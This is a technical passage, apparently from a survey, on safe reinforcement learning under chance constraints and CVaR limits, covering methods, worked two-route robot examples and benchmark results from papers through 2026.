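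Even though its policies cannot randomise, the chance constraint gives a better return than the best mixture, but only by 0.2%. The gain was much larger in an artificial problem with eight decision points, where the learned policies returned 4.40 under the chance constraint and 3.91 under the expected-cost limit. Markov's inequality was especially loose there because a single visit to the bad state could incur a cost of up to twice the threshold.

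When the method had to learn the grid's transition probabilities, it returned no policy from 1,000 or fewer samples per state-action pair. From 1,500 to 3,500 samples, its policies were no better than the best deterministic policy under the expected-cost limit. With 5,000, it found the optimum in all 60 trials. That is 4.4 million samples in total for a problem with 176 states. Every policy it returned was safe. The expected-cost method, which also had to allow for estimation errors, needed more than 10,000 samples per pair to return any policy.

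The planning step was easy in this test because Lu and Yi considered only 145 candidate policies and checked them all. Most use simple thresholds, such as discharging the battery when demand and charge are both high. The test therefore supports the claims about samples but does not show that the method can search a large set of policies.

### What is hard to compute

Finding the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard even if nothing is random and the agent knows the dynamics exactly, so more data would not help. Lu and Yi prove this with the knapsack problem, in which a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step, the agent takes or skips one item. Taking it earns its value as reward and adds its weight as cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget. Without randomness, the violation probability is either 0 or 1, so a policy is feasible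 exactly when its items fit.

The remaining-budget table solves this problem, but it can be enormous. If weights have many digits, the number of possible remaining capacities can double with every item. Rounding keeps the table small, but rounding up can reject plans that fit the budget, and rounding down can accept plans that exceed it. Suppose three errands must fit into a budget of 10. If each costs 3.3, they fit, but rounding up to whole units gives a total of 12 and rejects them. If each costs 3.4, they do not fit, but rounding down gives a total of 9 and accepts them.

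Lu and Yi round costs up, so their policies are safe but may lose return. McMahan and Zhu's *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies budgets that the accumulated cost must never exceed. It proves that if the budget is strict, even a non-trivial approximation to the best policy is NP-hard to compute. Unlike Lu and Yi's method, its algorithm underestimates accumulated costs, so it never rejects a feasible policy and achieves the optimal return, but the cost can reach B + ε or B(1 + ε) for a budget of B. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the largest possible cost is not too large compared with the budget or the size of the problem.

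*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a broader approximation method for deterministic policies. It covers limits on expected cost, budgets for every episode and budgets that apply at all times. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the desired accuracy, 1/ε. The method applies whenever a policy's cost can be computed recursively over time and states. McMahan's 2025 algorithm extends this kind of guarantee to chance constraints, again allowing the policy to exceed the limit slightly.

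The excess matters more for some limits than for others. A robot that may spend 10 seconds in a crowded corridor can probably spend 10.1. If the budget is a battery's charge, the designer can subtract the excess from the budget before planning, though this may rule out the only plan that would have worked.

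## Learning from the violation probability, from 2019

Lu and Yi's Bellman distributional certificates require a finite table of states, so they do not help with a robot controlled by a neural network. To train a network under a chance constraint, a policy gradient method needs the gradient of the violation probability with respect to the network's weights. An agent can estimate the probability by counting the episodes that violate the safety limit, but the count does not show which way to adjust the weights. Researchers first constrained a quantity that was easier to optimise, and later derived the gradient of the violation probability.

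### A cumulative limit that implies the chance constraint

In 2019 Paternain and colleagues replaced the violation probability with the average share of steps that are safe, which ordinary policy gradients can optimise.

The allowed share of unsafe steps has to be much smaller than the allowed share of unsafe episodes. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and at most 5% of episodes may contain an unsafe one. Every policy that meets this chance constraint is safe in at least 95% of its steps. But a policy with exactly one unsafe step in every episode is also safe in 95% of its steps, and it violates the constraint. Paternain and colleagues therefore raise the required share of safe steps from 1 − δ to 1 − δ/n, where n is the number of steps. Here that is 99.75%, or an average of at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, which is the budget that the union bound gives.

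A limit this tight may rule out every policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that some policy meets it if a policy exists whose violation probability is at most δ/n, which here is a twentieth of the probability the designer allowed.

In tasks that never end, the cost is discounted, and the guarantee covers only the first T steps. An unsafe step at time T counts γᵀ as much as one at the start, so the discounted number of unsafe steps must stay below δγᵀ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, protecting the first 100 steps requires a budget of about 0.018, and protecting the first 500 requires about 0.0003.

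### A multiplier for very high safety levels

Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, kept the chance constraint itself but assumed a differentiable model of the environment. They replaced the indicator that a step is safe, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit, with a smooth curve that rises steeply there. The product of these values over all steps, averaged over simulated episodes, approximates the probability that the whole episode is safe. Standard software can calculate its gradient by working backwards through the model. Under mild assumptions, this gradient converges to the gradient of the true probability as the curve gets steeper.

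Their multiplier resembles the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues without the derivative term. Its running sum of past shortfalls in safety causes a problem under a chance constraint, because a policy can fall far short of the required safety level but exceed it only slightly. Suppose the required level is 99.9% and the untrained policy is safe in half of its episodes. Ten updates at that level add 4.99 to the sum. Even if every later episode is safe, each update removes only 0.001, so the sum takes 4,990 updates to return to its old value, and the policy is far too cautious in the meantime.

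Peng and colleagues solve this with integral separation, a technique from control engineering. When the shortfall is large, they leave it out of the sum and set the multiplier from the current shortfall alone. They add only a fraction of a moderate shortfall to the sum, and all of a small one.

They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car whose speed varies at random. The car earns reward for driving fast and staying close, and must keep a minimum gap throughout 40 steps of 0.1 seconds each, with a probability of 90% or 99.9%. Their method met the constraint and earned the highest reward. A fixed penalty either broke the constraint or made training oscillate, depending on its weight, while an ordinary Lagrange multiplier overshot. But the constraint covers only four seconds of driving, and a probability of 99.9% is hard to measure even over that period. Each update used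 4,096 simulated episodes, so a policy exactly at the 99.9% limit would have about four violations per update, give or take two.

### The gradient of the violation probability

Most agents have no differentiable model. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove a formula for the gradient that needs only sampled episodes. (They first published it in an earlier paper.)

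Let G be 1 if every state in an episode is safe, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a safe episode is then the average of G. To see how it depends on the network's weights, write out the probability of one particular episode. It is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability of the chosen action and the environment's probability of the next state. The gradient of any probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum depend on the weights. Therefore

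∇P(safe) = E[G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability of action aₜ in state sₜ. The sum is called the score function. It points in the direction that would make the episode's actions more likely, so the formula reinforces everything the agent did in safe episodes. The gradient of the violation probability is the same with the opposite sign.

For the two-route robot, let the only weight be p, the probability of the fast route. The score is 1/p if the robot takes the fast route and −1/(1 − p) if it takes the slow one. Fast trips are safe with probability 0.8 and slow trips always are, so the formula gives

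p × 0.8 × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = −0.2

This is correct, because the probability of a safe trip is 1 − 0.2p.

Estimates from single trips are noisy. At p = 0.5, each is 2, 0 or −2, although the true value is −0.2, and it takes 8,900 trips to reach a standard error of 0.02. Because the average score is always zero, subtracting a constant from G doesn't change the estimate on average. If the agent subtracts 1, only trips with a slide give a nonzero estimate, and 900 trips are enough for the same accuracy. Mestres and colleagues include such a constant, called a baseline, in a more general version of the formula.

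Long episodes add to the noise. In an ordinary policy gradient, an action gets credit only for the rewards that follow it, but here its credit depends on the whole episode. If the robot fails at the last step, G is 0 and the agent learns nothing from its earlier steps. Chen and colleagues therefore also give an actor-critic version, which replaces G at each step with an estimate of the probability that the rest of the episode will be safe, or with 0 if the episode has already been unsafe. They prove that this lowers the variance of the factor that multiplies the score, but not of the full gradient estimate.

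### Comparison with the cumulative limit

The tightened cumulative limit is stricter than the chance constraint, so its best return is never higher. Chen and colleagues bound the difference. If the network can represent every policy, the difference is at most

λ δ (n − 1)/n

where λ is the optimal multiplier for the limit on the average share of safe steps.

For the two-route robot with δ = 0.1, the two returns are 6.4 and 8. If a trip has six states, including the safe start, then λ is 24 and the bound on the best return is 6.4 + 2 = 8.4, which is close to the true value. If a trip has ten states, λ rises to 40 and the bound becomes 10, which is the most the robot can earn anyway. Chen and colleagues point out that the two problems become the same at δ = 0, although the multiplier may grow as δ shrinks. They prove that the duality gap of the chance-constrained problem is no larger than the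 same quantity, but they do not show that it is zero, as it is for expected cost.

They used the gradient in a Lagrangian training loop. The theory guarantees that the policies are safe enough on average over training if each update nearly maximises the Lagrangian. In practice, they took one gradient step per update.

In one test, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a pad and stay within a speed limit throughout with a probability of at least 95%. Without a constraint, it kept to the limit in 84.3% of landings. A cumulative constraint raised this to 89.0%, the direct gradient to 93.3% and the actor-critic version to 95.3%. The actor-critic version's return was close to that of the unconstrained agent.

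The table shows results from two Safety Gym tasks, averaged over ten trained policies.

| Constraint | Point robot: return | Point robot: safety | Car: return | Car: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.79 | 80.59% | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| Cumulative | 5.63 | 89.39% | 7.85 | 89.38% |
| Violation probability, with critic | 6.76 | 94.30% | 14.62 | 99.06% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to their theorem, but the theorem can explain only the higher return. It compares the best policies under each constraint, and a policy that meets the tightened cumulative limit is at least as safe as the designer required. The cumulative agents were less safe than required, so they must have been trained to a looser limit or have failed to meet the one they were given. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 30 percentage points in safety for the car trained under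 the cumulative constraint.

In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) acknowledge that gradient noise can prevent learning on long tasks, and propose a compromise. They slide a window of fixed length along the episode and count the windows that contain an unsafe step. If the average number of such windows is at most δ, the chance constraint holds. A one-step window gives the cumulative limit, while a window as long as the episode gives the chance constraint itself, since there is only one window to count.

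Suppose the two-route robot makes a trip of ten states, and a slide takes up the last five. The table shows what each window allows when δ = 0.1.

| Window length | Windows spoiled by a slide | Largest p | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.17 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |

In this example, a window of up to six states doesn't help, because a slide still makes five windows unsafe. Longer windows waste less of the tolerance but make the gradient noisier. In tests with simulated balls and cars, Chen and Paternain found that intermediate windows gave a better trade-off between return and safety than either extreme.

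### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) show in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the best policy may need to choose between two quite different actions by tossing a biased coin. Gradient methods usually train a policy that spreads its actions around one preferred choice. The paper's chance constraint is stricter than the usual one, because from every safe state the agent must stay safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

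Suppose that in some state each action has a value, the expected return if the agent takes it and then follows the best policy, and a probability of staying safe. Plot each action as a point with these two numbers as coordinates. By randomising, the agent can reach any weighted average of the points. The best average that is safe enough lies on the upper edge of this region, and every point on that edge is either an action or lies on a straight line between two actions. Two actions are therefore always enough. If actions 1 and 2 have values v₁ and v₂ and safety probabilities u₁ and u₂, the agent chooses the probability w of action 1 to maximise

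w v₁ + (1 − w) v₂, subject to w u₁ + (1 − w) u₂ ≥ 1 − δ

The probability of choosing each action depends on the state. With δ = 0.1, the two-route robot takes the fast route half the time. At another junction, where the fast route causes a slide with probability 0.4, it would take that route a quarter of the time. If δ = 0, the agent has no reason to randomize, since an average safety probability of 1 requires both actions to be perfectly safe. Shen and colleagues prove the result for continuous states and actions, assuming rewards and dynamics are continuous.

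Computing the best coin for every state is intractable, so they make two simplifications for training. First, they replace the chance constraint with a limit on the discounted number of unsafe steps. They prove that this is strict enough if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and T is small enough, but they give no rule for choosing either. Second, they use one coin for all states:

1. Train several policies with an existing algorithm, each with a different limit.
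2. Measure the return and the safety of each.
3. Solve a small linear programme for the best mixture, which needs at most two of the policies.

If the agent tosses the coin once per episode, the mixture's return and safety are weighted averages of the two policies' values. In Shen and colleagues' published procedure, the agent tosses it at every time step, so the averages need not hold and Beutler and Ross's warning applies. For example, a robot that keeps switching between a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right may run into the obstacle.

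In a simulated test, a point had to travel past several dangerous regions. With a violation probability of 17%, the best deterministic policy earned an average reward of 0.87 and the coin-tossing policy earned 1.83. The deterministic policy always went around the dangerous regions. The coin-tossing policy sometimes took the short way between them, and made up for the risk by taking a wider detour the rest of the time. Once the designer tolerated violations in about 22% of runs, the deterministic policy could always take the short way, and the coin-tossing policy lost its advantage.

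Shen and colleagues also mixed policies trained with CPO and a variant of it on a Safety Gym task. Mixing raised the return only over ranges where each further increase in the limit improved the return more than the last. These tests limited expected cost. On this task, the violation probability rose roughly in proportion to the cost, which suggests that the gain from mixing would carry over to a chance constraint.

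### Safety margins for chemical plants

Chemical engineers often make medicines and other products in batches, and each batch must stay within limits on quantities such as temperature and concentration. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) enforce a chance constraint on the whole batch by moving each limit inwards by a safety margin, called a backoff. Suppose the temperature limit is 80 degrees, and at a certain time the simulated batches average 76 degrees with a 95th percentile of 79. The initial backoff is the 3 degrees between the average and the 95th percentile, so the average must stay below 77.

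Each limit is tightened by a backoff at each time, and a single factor scales all the backoffs. The algorithm simulates many batches, counts those that stay within the original limits throughout, and uses the count to calculate a cautious lower estimate of the probability of a safe batch. For example, if 90 out of 90 batches are safe, the engineer can be 99% confident that the probability is at least 95%. The algorithm then adjusts the factor by repeatedly halving the range of possible values until the lower estimate equals the required probability. During training, the agent receives a quadratic penalty for crossing the tightened limits.

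This procedure relies on an accurate simulator. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, warn that an agent exploits the mathematical quirks of the model it trains on, so its policy may break limits in the real plant. They learn the simulator from plant data with Gaussian processes, which predict the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. They use this uncertainty to set the size of the backoffs and as a penalty in the reward, so that the agent avoids conditions the data hardly cover.

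Mowbray and colleagues tuned the backoffs with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. The search has only one dimension per constraint, however many weights the policy network has. They tested the method on a bioprocess and compared it with nonlinear model predictive control, which recalculates the best plan from a model at every step. The learned policy satisfied the joint chance constraint even when the model did not match the plant.

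### Robust safe gradient flow

The methods so far check a policy mainly at the end of training. Robust safe gradient flow (RSGF), which Mestres and colleagues extended to chance constraints in November 2026, also limits how unsafe the policies can be during training.

Let V be the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit, so that V is negative for a policy with room to spare. For a chance constraint, V is the violation probability minus δ. At each update, RSGF looks for the change of weights ξ that is closest to the ordinary reward gradient and satisfies

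aV + ∇V · ξ + (b/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where a and b are positive numbers that the designer chooses. The weights then move by a fraction h of ξ. The middle term estimates how much ξ would raise V, and the last term allows for the error in that estimate. Far inside the limit, V is very negative and the algorithm can follow the reward gradient. Close to the limit, it can raise V only a little, and at the limit not at all. Above the limit, every permitted change lowers V. If no change satisfies the inequality, the algorithm ignores the reward and moves in the direction that lowers V fastest.

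For the two-route robot with δ = 0.1, V is 0.2p − 0.1. With a = b = 1 and h = 0.5, a robot that starts at p = 0.3 raises p to 0.37, 0.42 and then 0.46, approaching the limit of 0.5 from below. When p is above 0.6, no change satisfies the inequality, so a robot that starts at p = 1 first lowers p by 0.1 per update.

A real agent has to estimate V and both gradients from a batch of episodes. Mestres and colleagues bound the resulting error. With high probability, if the first policy is safe, no policy during training exceeds the limit by more than a margin c, and if the first policy is unsafe, each update multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ah until it falls to roughly the same margin. Part of the margin comes from random sampling and vanishes as the batches grow, and the rest comes from any systematic bias in the estimates. A designer who wants no violation can tighten the limit by c in advance.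 The guarantee applies to a fixed number of updates, and the chance that it fails grows in proportion to that number. It also requires V to vary smoothly with the weights and the inequality to have a solution at every update.

They also prove that the algorithm comes close to a policy that satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. As with other gradient methods, this policy may be only locally optimal.

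### Trials on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone in simulation, then ran them on the real robots without further training. They first tried the chance constraint directly, but the all-or-nothing indicator tended to stall learning. They suggest the signal was too sparse. An untrained humanoid that fails in nearly every episode gets almost no information about which actions were less bad.

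They therefore used a smoothed version of the cumulative limit, so the robots first used to test chance constraints now learned from a cost budget. An unsafe step has a cost slightly below 1. A safe step has a negative cost, which reaches −δ/n only when the robot is far from danger, where n is the number of steps. The average total cost must be at most 0. Without a discount, this implies the chance constraint, for the same reason as the tightened limit of 2019.

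The humanoid learned three tasks, each with its own safety limits.

| Task | Safety limits |
|---|---|
| Walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, centre of pressure between the feet's contact points |
| Squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high |
| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high |

Mestres and colleagues repeated the simulated training with five random seeds. On all three tasks, RSGF violated the limits in far fewer episodes than unconstrained PPO, and on walking it ended with a comparable reward. On squatting, it was safer than CPO and performed the task better. It was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and earned nearly the same reward.

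PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF on squatting when the penalty weight was right. RSGF's advantage there is that the designer does not have to find this weight, which Mestres and colleagues say depends strongly on the task. However, RSGF has its own settings, including *a*, which was 0.00002 for the humanoid and 0.1 for the drone.

The drone had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds, while some obstacles drifted at random and others flew towards it. Here Mestres and colleagues compared RSGF with PPO, using penalties for coming too close and for crashing in PPO's reward. PPO earned a higher return but violated the safety limits more often, and its training became unstable when they increased the penalties. RSGF kept the violation rate low throughout training. On the real drone, its policy avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena. The paper gives no success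 rates for either real robot, so the numerical evidence comes from simulation.

### The gap between the theorem and the robots

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all the conditions of their theorems. One condition is that the number of episodes per update must grow slightly faster than the number of weights. For a network with 200,000 weights, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1% per update, the formula requires about 700 million episodes. For squatting and crawling, they collected 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots. Their step sizes also did not meet the theorem's condition.

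The estimates are also biased. In practice, PPO computes a complete update, and the algorithm replaces that update only if it violates the inequality. PPO's update combines many small steps and relies on learned predictions of future reward, and Mestres and colleagues have no tight bound on the resulting bias. On the crawling task, they lowered the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, although the theorem assumes a fixed limit.

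Even if every condition held, the guarantees would be much weaker than the safety the robots achieved. With the settings for squatting, the factor 1 − ah is 0.99999, so over the roughly 6,000 training updates the theorem would guarantee only that an initial excess shrinks by about 6%. The discount also weakens the link to the chance constraint. Mestres and colleagues used γ = 0.99 because it worked better than no discount, and they bound the extra violation probability it can cause. For an episode of 500 steps with δ = 0.1, the resulting limit on the violation probability is about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. They suggest a stricter budget that would restore the guarantee but make the robot more cautious.

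## Average cost and the worst episodes

Chance constraints ignore the size of a violation, and expected-cost constraints let safe episodes offset dangerous ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise that averages the cost of only the worst episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev developed methods to optimise CVaR around 2000, and financial engineers used these methods on investment portfolios before researchers applied them to reinforcement learning.

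### What CVaR measures

Let F⁻¹(u) be the u-quantile of the episode cost C, the level that C stays at or below with probability u. The CVaR of the worst fraction α of episodes is the average of the highest quantiles:

CVaR(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

With α = 0.1 and 100 recorded episodes, this is simply the average cost of the ten costliest.

Keeping CVaR within a budget d also limits the violation probability. Suppose more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than d. The worst fraction α then contains only such episodes, so its average is above d as well. If CVaR is at most d, it follows that

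P(C > d) ≤ α

The reverse does not hold, as the two-route robot shows.

| Policy | Mean cost | Probability that cost exceeds 2 | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always bumpy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always fast | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Fast on half of trips, otherwise slow | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Fast on a fifth of trips, otherwise slow | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2 |

The fast and bumpy routes have the same mean cost, but the worst tenth of trips costs 5 on the fast route and 1 on the bumpy route. The fourth policy satisfies a chance constraint with a threshold of 2 and δ = 0.1, yet its worst tenth costs two and a half times the threshold. If the bumpy route is closed, a CVaR budget of 2 allows the fast route on only a fifth of trips, for a return of 6.8 instead of 8. If a slide lasted fifty steps instead of five, the same budget would allow the fast route on only one trip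 in fifty.

A second formula for CVaR is easier to optimise:

CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α }

The best cut-off ν is the (1 − α)-quantile of cost, which financial engineers call the value at risk. Setting ν = 0 instead gives E[C]/α, and requiring this to stay below d gives the same limit as Markov's inequality. Choosing the best ν can make the limit less conservative. For the bumpy route, ν = 0 gives 10 and ν = 1 gives the true CVaR of 1, so with a CVaR budget of 2 the robot can take this route on every trip. Under the limit from Markov's inequality, it could take the route on only one trip in five.

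### Learning under a CVaR limit

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, used the second formula to extend the Lagrangian training loop. After each batch of episodes, their algorithm makes three updates:

1. Raise ν if more than a fraction α of the episodes cost at least ν, and lower it if fewer do.
2. Change the policy to increase the return minus (λ/α) max(0, C − ν).
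3. Raise the multiplier λ if the estimated CVaR is above the budget, and lower it otherwise.

The cut-off changes fastest and the multiplier slowest. In their actor-critic versions, Chow and colleagues add a running balance to the state, as Sauté RL later did, but their balance starts at ν instead of the budget. Their versions for chance constraints replace the excess over ν with a 1 for every episode that reaches the threshold.

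The experiments tested both kinds of limit on a buyer who must decide when to accept a price that repeatedly doubles or halves at random. Under the chance constraint, the total cost could reach 3 or more in at most 5% of episodes. Under the CVaR limit, the total cost could average at most 3 over the worst 5% of episodes. The table shows the better of two versions of the actor-critic with a CVaR limit.

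| Method | Mean cost | 95th percentile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.18 | 4.01 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.33 | 1.28 | 2.15 |

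The chance-constrained actor-critic met its limit, but its worst 5% of episodes had higher costs than those of the actor-critic with no limit. The policies with a CVaR limit stayed well below 3, and Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima. The CVaR method also needs a lot of data, because the agent can learn to reduce tail costs only from the costliest 5% of episodes. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 simulated episodes per update.

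Chow and colleagues prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy, and there is reason to expect no more from a Lagrangian method. Suppose the worst tenth of the robot's trips may cost at most 1 on average. Always taking the bumpy route meets this limit, and so does taking the fast route on one trip in ten and the slow route otherwise. Now suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose between these two policies. It slides on 1% of all trips, at a cost of 5, and takes the bumpy route on half of all trips, at a cost of 1. The worst tenth then costs (0.01 × 5 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 1.4 on average, which exceeds the limit. Under an expected-cost or chance constraint, by contrast, a coin toss between two feasible policies is always feasible. The proof that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap uses this property, so the proof does not carry over to CVaR.

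A similar problem arises when the designer limits the highest cost of any single step. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the duality gap can then be positive even with two states and a policy that stays strictly below the limit. At each update, their algorithm reduces the larger of a scaled-down loss of reward and the excess over the limit, without using a multiplier.

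### Cost critics that predict a distribution

An ordinary cost critic predicts the mean future cost of an action, which contains no information about the tail. A distributional critic predicts how the future cost varies. The simplest kind assumes a normal distribution, so it only has to learn a mean Q and a variance V. The variance has its own Bellman equation:

V(s, a) = γ² (E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[Q(s′, a′)])

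The first term is the uncertainty that will remain after the next step, and the second is the difference the next step makes. For a normal distribution and α = 0.1, CVaR is Q + 1.755√V. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) uses this normal approximation because training has to compute CVaR for every stored step. It also draws α at random for each episode and gives it to the policy as an input, so an operator can adjust the policy's caution after training.

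*Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) describes worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which first appeared in 2021. WCSAC replaces the mean cost with the critic's CVaR estimate in both the penalty on each action and the rule that adjusts the multiplier. Yang first tested it on a navigation task with one fixed hazard and a budget of 15.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
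|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Multiplier on expected cost | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

The agent trained with a multiplier on expected cost kept its average cost within the budget, but nearly all of that cost came from a tenth of its episodes, which had far higher costs than the unconstrained agent's worst episodes. WCSAC with α = 0.1 brought the worst tenth of episodes within the budget, but its return was considerably lower.

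The normal approximation can underestimate the tail. Suppose one trip in ten on a route ends in a slide, with a cost of 5, and the other trips cost 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the formula gives a CVaR of about 3.1 for the worst tenth of trips. The true CVaR is 5, because every trip in that tenth costs 5. With a CVaR budget of 4, the route would be within the limit by the critic's estimate but would actually exceed it.

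Yang's second version uses a network that takes a state, an action and a number τ between 0 and 1, and predicts the τ-quantile of future cost. Its training loss weights underestimates by τ and overestimates by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate therefore counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction up until only one outcome in ten exceeds it. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm averages the predictions for several values of τ drawn between 1 − α and 1.

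In a toy problem whose cost distribution had two separate peaks, the normal version exceeded its limit on the worst tenth, while the quantile version stayed within it. On a task where a car has to press buttons, the costlier half of the quantile version's episodes had an average cost of 20.1, within the budget of 25, compared with 63.0 for the normal version. But the quantile version hardly did the task, with a return of 0.64 compared with 21.4 for an unconstrained agent.

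### When caution prevents exploration

A low return does not prove that the limit is too strict, because the agent may have failed to find a better policy that meets it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) demonstrates this in a maze similar to the two-route robot's choice. A short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and a long path always costs 4. The CVaR limit requires the worst 5% of episodes to cost at most 5 on average. If the guard appears with probability 0.15, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7, so an agent with an expected-cost constraint takes it, but only the long path meets the CVaR limit.

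WCSAC found the long path in 60% of training runs, and in 30% when the guard appeared with probability 0.1. In the other runs it took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long path and so stopped exploring it. Their algorithm, optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), trains several critics from different starting weights. Where the critics disagree, the agent has little experience, so ORAC assumes a higher reward and a lower tail cost than the critics' average when it chooses actions to explore. The policy it trains for later use does not rely on these optimistic values. ORAC found the long path in 100% of runs, and in 80% when the guard appeared with probability 0.1.

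### The worst tenth on standard benchmarks

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming measured costs in the worst episodes for five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps and called it tail-safe if its ten highest-cost episodes averaged no more than the budget of 25. Each row of the table is an average over one to four training runs.

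| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Worst tenth relative to budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO with multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC with multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO with multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
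| PointGoal2 | TRPO with multiplier | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC with multiplier | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO with multiplier | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

No policy was tail-safe. Only CPO fits the paper's title, because it was the only one of the nine to stay within the budget on average. About three quarters of CPO's cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes.

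Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints, with 29 training runs on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

| Family | Runs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | 13 | Pursue reward only in states from which a critic predicts that the agent can stay safe |
| Budget as state | 4 | Track the remaining budget, as in Sauté RL |
| Tail-driven multiplier | 12 | Adjust the multiplier by the tail cost of the last ten training episodes |
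| Quantile critic | 9 | Penalise each action by its predicted CVaR |

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only two families were tested, the cost of the worst tenth was 200 to 420. The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because each configuration had a single random seed and only 17 points on PointGoal1, one of them unconstrained, had the full 100-episode test. The multiplier driven by the tail also had a very noisy signal, because the worst tenth of ten episodes is one episode.

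### A tail-aware method on eight tasks

Tetteh and Fleming's test method, OQ-SAC, adapts ORAC. It combines optimistic exploration with quantile critics, trains more often on costly steps, and uses a fixed penalty weight for each task. They compared it with standard methods on four locomotion tasks, where a robot has a speed limit, and four navigation tasks with many hazards. Most results are averages over three seeds.

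| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: mean cost | OQ-SAC: worst tenth | SAC with multiplier: return | SAC with multiplier: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 99 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
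| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 88 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

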